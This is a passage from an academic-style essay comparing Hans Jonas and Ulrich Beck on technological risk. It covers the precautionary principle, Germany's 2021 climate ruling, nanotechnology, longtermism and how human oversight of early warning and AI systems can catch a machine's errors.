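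This is the best reason for putting a duty before politics. Jonas denies that even a unanimous humanity would have the right to end itself. People can accept that limit without accepting his philosophy of nature, just as they can support a constitutional right without agreeing on where rights come from. The limit could give Beck's society, with its constant disputes, a standard that protest movements cannot be relied on to supply. But it would not settle most of those disputes. Nitrate in drinking water, for example, does not threaten humanity's existence, so people would still have to decide how much to allow.

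The other half of Jonas's duty requires future life to be genuinely human, but as Beck points out, a profession can change the meaning of the words in which a philosopher states such a duty. Beck observes that doctors now help to determine what counts as life and death, for instance when a patient's brain has failed but the heart still beats. When a Harvard committee proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death in 1968, Jonas objected that nobody knew exactly where the border between life and death lay and that the demand for organs should have no part in drawing it. Hospitals adopted the new criterion anyway and legislatures wrote it into law, which illustrates Beck's point even if the committee was right.

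Beck's account also makes it harder to say whom Jonas's duty binds. Jonas holds that responsibility grows with power, and his models are the parent and the statesman, who know that others depend on them. Beck's geneticists are a small group of employees doing their normal work. They are changing the conditions of family life, but they gain no corresponding power, and their employer can replace them. Beck argues that in sub-politics people can cause large effects without comparable power or awareness. Organized irresponsibility also lets each participant blame the system. A geneticist may therefore agree fully with Jonas's call to act responsibly and still find nothing in her own job that threatens the future of mankind. Jonas did see that his imperative applied mainly to public policy, so the force of his answer depends largely on what he thought governments should be like.

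### Who should decide

Jonas's discussion of who should decide is the most criticised part of *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He doubted that voters would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary. He asked whether the communist states of his day might be better at imposing them, and he saw an advantage of autocracy in rulers' ability to carry out unpopular decisions without winning consent. Chacón Aguirre picks out his call for "politically imposed social discipline" and his openness, in principle, to "noble lies", a term from readings of Plato for falsehoods that rulers tell for the common good. Such passages exposed Jonas to the charge of favouring an ecological dictatorship. Chacón Aguirre sees a related danger in the idea of genuine humanity, because someone would have to claim to know what it is and rule on behalf of those who do not.

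In Jonas's defence, he was comparing forms of government and did not recommend any existing dictatorship, and he had fled one himself. Later in the book he attacks Marxist utopianism at length, above all Ernst Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*, partly because the planet could not supply the abundance it promised. Dinneen reads the heuristics of fear as a way of persuading the public to change voluntarily. This fits much of what Jonas wrote, but not the noble lie, because people who have been deceived about the purpose of a policy have not agreed to it.

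Beck would have rejected the choice between control by an autocrat and control by a parliament, although he was not writing about Jonas when he discussed political reform. He would have done so because he thought "modern society has no control center". Firms, laboratories, families and courts all change how people live, and ministers often learn of the change afterwards. At the end of *Risk Society* he sketches three possible futures, which could overlap.

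Beck considers a return to industrial society the likely outcome. In that case, governments put growth and jobs first and trust later technology to deal with the dangers. Politicians have to answer for side effects they do not control, while the businesses that cause them do not. Beck expects this to make voters cynical. If a danger that officials have long denied then turns into a crisis, people may call for a "strong hand", and he does not rule out a return of Germany's past in some other form. He fears that ignoring an ecological crisis could lead to the kind of strong government Jonas had considered as a remedy.

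A second possibility is to extend democracy to technology. Parliament would debate microelectronics or genetic engineering before the main decisions on their use were made, perhaps with the help of "modernization parliaments" in which experts from several fields examined plans. An ecological version of the welfare state would insure people against illness from polluted food and air, and victims would not have to prove what had made them ill. Beck likes these aims, but he worries about bureaucracy and about scientists ruling by authority, and he thinks the plan still assumes that technology can be steered from the centre.

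Beck favours what he calls differential politics. Decisions would still come from many places, but each place would have critics whom nobody could silence. This requires independent courts and media, but he thinks they are not enough, because outsiders often cannot recognise a technical risk or do not know of a safer method. He therefore wants to protect criticism inside professions and firms. Engineers should be free to report the dangers they see at work, a right he compares to the right to strike. Experts within a field, such as medicine or nuclear physics, should debate plans with one another in public before the plans go ahead. Parliament would set the legal framework, protect rights and look for agreement.

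This gives Beck a strong argument against autocracy. If people discover dangers by contradicting the experts, a ruler who suppresses contradiction loses information he needs to rule well. Soviet officials told the world nothing about Chernobyl for two days, and a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout before they spoke. Jonas's case for autocracy assumes that rulers have the right insights, but it is hard to see how rulers would keep those insights if they suppressed contradiction.

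The critics Beck relies on may not be able to stop anything. Many people criticised in vitro fertilisation while the clinics' waiting lists grew. A legal right to report a fault does not give an engineer the power to shut down the plant. Beck calls the question of how to organise all this "a completely unwritten page" and declines to go into detail. He also admits that mass unemployment was shielding companies from public pressure, so his controls would be weakest when people most needed jobs. Jonas doubted that much the same people would be willing to make sacrifices.

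German law has since combined a duty close to Jonas's with Beck's means, in a way neither of them quite described. Chacón Aguirre concedes that the charge of dictatorship against Jonas has no easy answer, but points out that Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution in 1994, a year after Jonas died. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against part of a climate law because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when they would have severely limited people's freedom. Chacón Aguirre counts this as support for Jonas, but citizens won the case by Beck's means, bringing complaints to an independent court and relying on published science. Such a court can hold a government only to duties that elected majorities have already accepted, so someone has to persuade those majorities first, without lying to them.

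### Four hundred reactors

Suppose that 400 reactors run for 40 years, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a severe accident. That makes 16,000 reactor-years. If the accidents are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16,000 ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6%.

Jonas would ask whether humanity itself is at stake. In a reactor accident it is not, so the wager argument does not forbid the reactors, at 1.6% or any other figure. His strictest rule therefore does not apply to one of the technologies his readers most wanted to stop.

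Beck would ask who set the rate and what it leaves out. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactive material. That suggests a rate nearer to one per 10,000 reactor-years, which would raise the chance of at least one accident in the example from 1.6% to about 80%. Accidents are also not always independent, since a single tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima. Newer reactors may well be safer than the past average, but that is also an estimate, often made by the people who build them.

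Beck goes further and says that, strictly speaking, even actual accidents cannot refute such a forecast, because an unlikely event may always happen. This is true, but accidents can still make a forecast very hard to believe. If the rate were one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two or more such accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in 5,000, so it would be reasonable to reject the estimate if they occurred. Critics can use probability in this way, and Beck was too quick to leave it to the engineers.

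His complaint that safety studies leave out the spread of nuclear weapons is more useful. If a reactor programme makes nuclear war even slightly more likely, something much closer to the existence of humanity may be at stake, and Jonas's ban may apply. The accident rate doesn't measure this risk, so someone would have to study which countries used civilian programmes to obtain weapons, and compare the danger of weapons spreading with the dangers of producing the same electricity in other ways.

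## How later debates on catastrophic risk used Jonas and Beck

West German officials had the precautionary principle, a rule for acting on unproven dangers, before either Jonas or Beck published his book. Many writers now credit it to Jonas. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who co-edited a large collection of essays on him, did so in 2008, and Chacón Aguirre lists it among the terms that *The Imperative of Responsibility* gave to public debate.

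### Where the precautionary principle came from

The German name for the precautionary principle is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for taking care of something beforehand. Hupffer and Engelmann (2017), in *O princípio responsabilidade de H. Jonas como contraponto ao avanço (ir)responsável*, date its appearance in German law to clean-air legislation of 1974, five years before Jonas's book. Waldman, Sampaio and Munhoz (2017), in *O princípio da precaução e o princípio de responsabilidade de Hans Jonas*, look for its roots in the 1930s, in German ideas of the state as a good household manager, though they give little detail. By 1985 officials had spelled out that the principle required them to look for risks early, reduce them before there was proof if the damage could be serious and irreversible, and keep the cost in proportion to the likely benefit.

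The principle then spread through agreements on the North Sea to the Rio Declaration of 1992, where governments limited it to cost-effective measures. The European Commission said in 2000 that precaution means managing risks, not reducing them to zero.

None of these authors shows that the drafters of the clean-air law had read Jonas's 1972 lecture, which came before the law but appeared in English in an American journal. Jonas does not mention the law, and Bertrand Guillaume points out that he never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip*. He wrote of *Vorsicht*, ordinary caution.

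The two principles also differ in content, and Guillaume finds them "far from close". Under the legal principle, officials take provisional measures and revise them as research comes in. Suppose a government suspends trials of a chemical meant to cool the atmosphere. If ten years of studies find no harm, the government has a reason under the legal principle to lift the suspension. On Guillaume's reading, Jonas thought that uncertainty about such technologies would never go away and that the mere possibility of catastrophe justified restraint. Jonas might therefore have opposed lifting the suspension even after those studies.

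Guillaume takes Jonas's side. He thinks economic considerations have weakened the legal principle so much that it has become a subtle version of the belief in mastering nature that it was meant to correct. Waldman and colleagues want to strengthen the principle instead. They use Jonas's ethics to justify a strict reading that requires the state and society to prove that a new product is compatible with the continuation of life on Earth, which nobody could prove for a new product or for most existing ones.

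Lawyers and philosophers later used Jonas's work to explain why anyone should follow the precautionary principle, though he did not invent it. His influence on them is easy to document because they cite him.

### Why the Larrères prefer precaution

Some of Jonas's readers adopted the precautionary principle because they disliked Jonas's own principle. Among them were the French philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist Raphaël Larrère, who wrote *Du bon usage de la nature* (1997). Santos and Souza (2018) summarise their objections in *Técnica e ética ambiental*. The Larrères think Jonas understood technology clearly but drew the wrong political conclusion. He begins with one catastrophic future and asks people to fear it, much as preachers threaten believers with hell when they cannot make them love the good. In their view, the resulting ethic of sacrifice leaves people little room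 to look for other solutions.

The Larrères want precaution to start an inquiry. Whoever introduces a technology has to investigate its long-term effects, and the public then debates the findings, along with what people know about where they live. Santos and Souza distinguish this from a stricter version of the principle, which requires people to abstain. The Larrères also value nature for itself and see people as members of it, whereas Jonas puts humans first whenever the two conflict.

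The Larrères' criticism of fear is partly unfair, because Jonas distinguished fear that discourages people from acting from the fear that belongs to responsibility, which moves them to protect something. But Santos and Souza quote him as wanting the necessary limits on growth to come about voluntarily if possible and by force if necessary, and the Larrères had good reason to object to that.

They have more trouble with a question that Santos and Souza take from C. Semde, another critic of Jonas: why would a statesman who wants to stay in power sacrifice the urgent needs of living citizens for a citizen who is only "virtual"? Semde meant this as an objection to Jonas, but it applies at least as well to public debate, since everyone taking part is alive and many vote.

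Bruno Latour, the French philosopher and sociologist of science, also read Jonas closely and disagreed with him about politics. According to Chacón Aguirre, Latour shared Jonas's concern with care and caution and endorsed the precautionary principle that France had written into its constitution. But he thought Jonas was telling people to obey nature. For Latour, nature cannot dictate what preserving it requires, so people have to decide that politically.

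### Dupuy: treating the catastrophe as certain

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy made Jonas's method more extreme. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which discusses Jonas at length, he argues that the precautionary principle rests on the mistaken assumption that people fail to act because they lack knowledge. Dupuy thinks that people often know enough about a coming disaster but do not believe it will happen. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a war between France and Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

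Dupuy argues that people who picture the future as a set of branches can always hope to end up on a better one. He therefore asks them to think of the future as fixed, with the catastrophe as part of it, and to look back from that future at what they are doing now. This goes further than Jonas, who only gave the bad forecast priority over the good one.

This leads to a problem that Jonas had noticed when he defended prophets of doom. If a warning works, the catastrophe never happens and the forecast turns out to be false. People who understand this in advance have no reason to believe the forecast, so the warning fails. Dupuy takes his answer from nuclear deterrence. Nobody fears a threat that is certain never to lead to war, so deterrence depends on the remaining possibility of an accident. Dupuy likewise wants an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent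 that future, barring an accident.

An invented example shows what is difficult about this. Suppose that a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that people do more to prevent it the more firmly they expect it. If forecasters announce a probability p and everyone believes them, the actual probability becomes

0.4 × (1 − p).

If forecasters announce that there is no danger, the actual probability of disaster is 40%, and if they announce certain disaster, it falls to zero. If the actual probability falls linearly as the announced probability p rises, the only accurate forecast satisfies p = 0.4 × (1 − p), so p is about 29%. Honest forecasters would therefore leave people with a 29% chance of a disaster that they could have prevented by announcing it as certain.

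Dupuy would reject this model, because he denies that ordinary probabilities describe the uncertainty he has in mind. He wants people to adopt the belief knowingly, as a discipline, rather than be deceived into it. But it is hard to sincerely believe that a catastrophe is certain while working to prevent it, and people who have survived several supposedly certain catastrophes will probably stop listening. The 29% forecast is less frightening, but forecasters can repeat it without losing their credibility.

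### Future generations in German law

Article 20a of Germany's constitution, added in 1994, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations."

In the 2021 climate case, the Federal Constitutional Court relied on a carbon budget from the German Advisory Council on the Environment, which Beck had attacked in 1986 for reassuring people with average levels of lead. The council had estimated that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share towards a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The emissions that the climate law allowed up to 2030 would have used up nearly all of this budget. The judges considered the estimate uncertain but good enough to act on.

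The judges came very close to Jonas when they held that people who are not yet born have no fundamental rights but that the state still has a duty towards them. Jonas had argued for just such a duty, one that does not depend on anyone's right. The judges' standard of evidence was nearer to the precautionary principle. They said that under scientific uncertainty lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm, so a frightening possibility unsupported by evidence would not be enough.

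The complainants, some of them young, won because their own future freedom was at stake. Chacón Aguirre stresses the judges' statement that even "serious losses of freedom" might one day be justified to prevent climate change, and he thinks Jonas anticipated this. That is true but incomplete, because the judges were explaining why Germany had to cut emissions earlier, so that the losses would be smaller. They also let complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal bring their case but did not give them the same protection.

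Article 20a does not mention Jonas, and Chacón Aguirre, who writes that the amendment echoed him, cites no passage in the ruling or any other official text that does. Without better evidence, the amendment can only be said to resemble Jonas's ideas. His bestseller may well have helped make the amendment popular, but by 1994 the drafters could have found the same idea in many places. The United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987, for example, had made the needs of future generations part of the usual definition of sustainable development.

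### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Materials can behave differently at that size, and some particles can pass through cell membranes. Hupffer and Engelmann argue that manufacturers began selling such products before anyone had properly studied the dangers. They cite an estimate that only $15 million to $40 million of the $9 billion spent on nanotechnology worldwide around 2006 went into research on its risks.

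They also draw on two 2016 reports from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first, the OECD admitted that existing methods for testing nanomaterials had limitations. In the second, it reported that people were recycling or throwing away products containing nanomaterials along with ordinary rubbish, and that few studies had followed the particles afterwards.

Hupffer and Engelmann take from Jonas the rule that the bad forecast has priority when experts are uncertain, and they equate it with the environmental lawyers' maxim of deciding in favour of the environment when in doubt. They want universities to teach future scientists to ask Jonas's questions, such as whether a researcher may gamble with other people's interests and whether science should sometimes censor itself, but they do not want to stop nanotechnology.

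They also change what Jonas says about the future. They quote him as saying that someone who does not exist makes no claim to exist, yet they write that future generations have a right to claim existence. Jonas had refused to base the duty on such a right.

The case may not need Jonas at all. Poisonous particles in sunscreen or landfill could harm many people, but Hupffer and Engelmann do not show that these particles threaten humanity's existence, so the wager argument does not apply. The ordinary precautionary principle would be enough to support better tests, separate waste collection and more money for safety research. One of their examples is also difficult for any simple rule of caution. Engineers can use nanomaterials to clean contaminated land, but the particles might spread uncontrollably. Sunstein would point out that leaving the contamination in the ground is dangerous too. Hupffer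 and Engelmann report the sensible suggestion that engineers should first look for a less risky way to clean it up.

Much of what they describe sounds like Beck, though they do not cite him. The particles are invisible, the official tests are inadequate, and the public serves as the test population.

### Human extinction and longtermism

Jonas's strictest argument does apply to extinction. In *La última frontera de la filosofía*, Moreta Reyes (2025) combines Jonas's ideas with those of two later philosophers, Derek Parfit, who wrote *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea of existential risk. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom's examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that does not share human aims.

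Moreta Reyes draws on Jonas for a reason to care about the distant future and on Parfit's non-identity problem for a way to think about it. Suppose a government chooses an energy policy that causes a climate catastrophe in 200 years. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive then would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Parfit concluded that people must compare outcomes without asking whether any particular person is worse off.

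Jonas had avoided the same problem without stating it. The first duty in his ethics is that human beings should exist, and it is not owed to any particular future person. Moreta Reyes draws this comparison himself and does not show that Parfit or Bostrom took anything from Jonas.

The next step is longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it multiplies a very large number of future lives by a small change in risk. Moreta Reyes attributes to Bostrom a figure of 10^16 people if humanity survives for another million years at about its present size. That is too high for those assumptions. Eight billion people replaced every 80 years for a million years makes

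8,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 / 80 = 10^14.

Bostrom gets 10^16 lives by assuming that a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years. The argument is almost as strong with the smaller figure of 10^14, because lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would still be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Moreta Reyes says that longtermism turns the imperative of Jonas and Parfit into a practical programme. This leaves out Jonas's wager argument, in which he forbids staking humanity's existence whatever the expected gain. If a technology would let people settle other planets and so multiply the number of future lives by ten, someone who only adds up expected lives should accept any risk of extinction below 90% to get it. Few longtermists would accept that bet. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which is much closer to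 Jonas's position but differs from maximising expected lives.

Jonas and Bostrom also disagree about what should survive. Bostrom favours using technology to enhance human beings. On his definition, a humanity that stayed forever as it is now might count as an existential catastrophe, because it would never have reached its potential. Jonas required *genuine* human life, and he could have seen the successful redesign of the species as the catastrophe. Anyone who combines their views has to choose between them on this point. Moreta Reyes thinks an ethics of the future must leave open whether it is protecting *Homo sapiens* or consciousness in any form, and defers the choice to future research.

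He discusses the objection that nobody can know an action's effects over thousands of years, and answers that we should prefer strategies that look good under many different assumptions, such as international cooperation. This is more useful than relying on the bad forecast alone, because it offers some guidance even when every option has a bad forecast. But it does not settle whether a government should permit a particular AI system, and he mentions AI only as one danger among several.

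### Artificial intelligence and hidden risks

Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, began with Beck rather than Jonas, and with machines already in use rather than extinction. He thought speculation about killer robots drew attention away from the systems people had started to trust. He took from Beck the point that the senses cannot detect modern hazards. A person using an AI system sees an answer but not the choices about data and design behind it, and may assume that machines have no biases.

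One of his examples is MYCIN, an early medical program. The computer scientist John McCarthy entered data about a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it because nobody had thought to include the fact that men do not become pregnant. Current language models would easily detect the mistake. That makes them more useful, but it may also make their remaining mistakes harder to notice, because those mistakes no longer look absurd.

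Beck's comparison fits software imperfectly. A laboratory can test milk for DDT, but no one can try every possible input to a complex program. Ahuja quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Beck's later example of CFCs is a closer parallel.

His most alarming example is from October 1960, when the American missile warning system reported, with 99.9% certainty, that the Soviet Union had launched an attack. The officers on duty saw no predicted targets on their map. They also knew that the system was four days old and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, so they did nothing. Radar in Greenland had picked up the moon rising over Norway, which the engineers had not allowed for.

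The system would not count as AI today, but Ahuja uses the incident to argue for keeping people involved in such decisions. The incident is good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistake when they have other information and time to think. It is weaker evidence that they usually will, since we can't tell from one success how often people defer to a machine that is wrong. It also counts against a simple rule of believing the worst forecast. If the officers had believed this one and fired back, they might have caused the war that the system was supposed to warn them about.

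Beck's idea of organized irresponsibility applies here too. If the officers had launched missiles, they could have blamed the 99.9% reading, the engineers could have blamed a specification that left out the moon, and the commanders could have blamed both. The result would have violated Jonas's imperative, but the imperative would not have helped anyone decide which of them should have prevented it.

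Few of these writers use both thinkers. Guillaume, Hupffer and Engelmann, Santos and Souza, Chacón Aguirre and Moreta Reyes all write about Jonas, but none lists a work by Beck in their references. Alencastro, who compares the two men's accounts of risk, is an exception.
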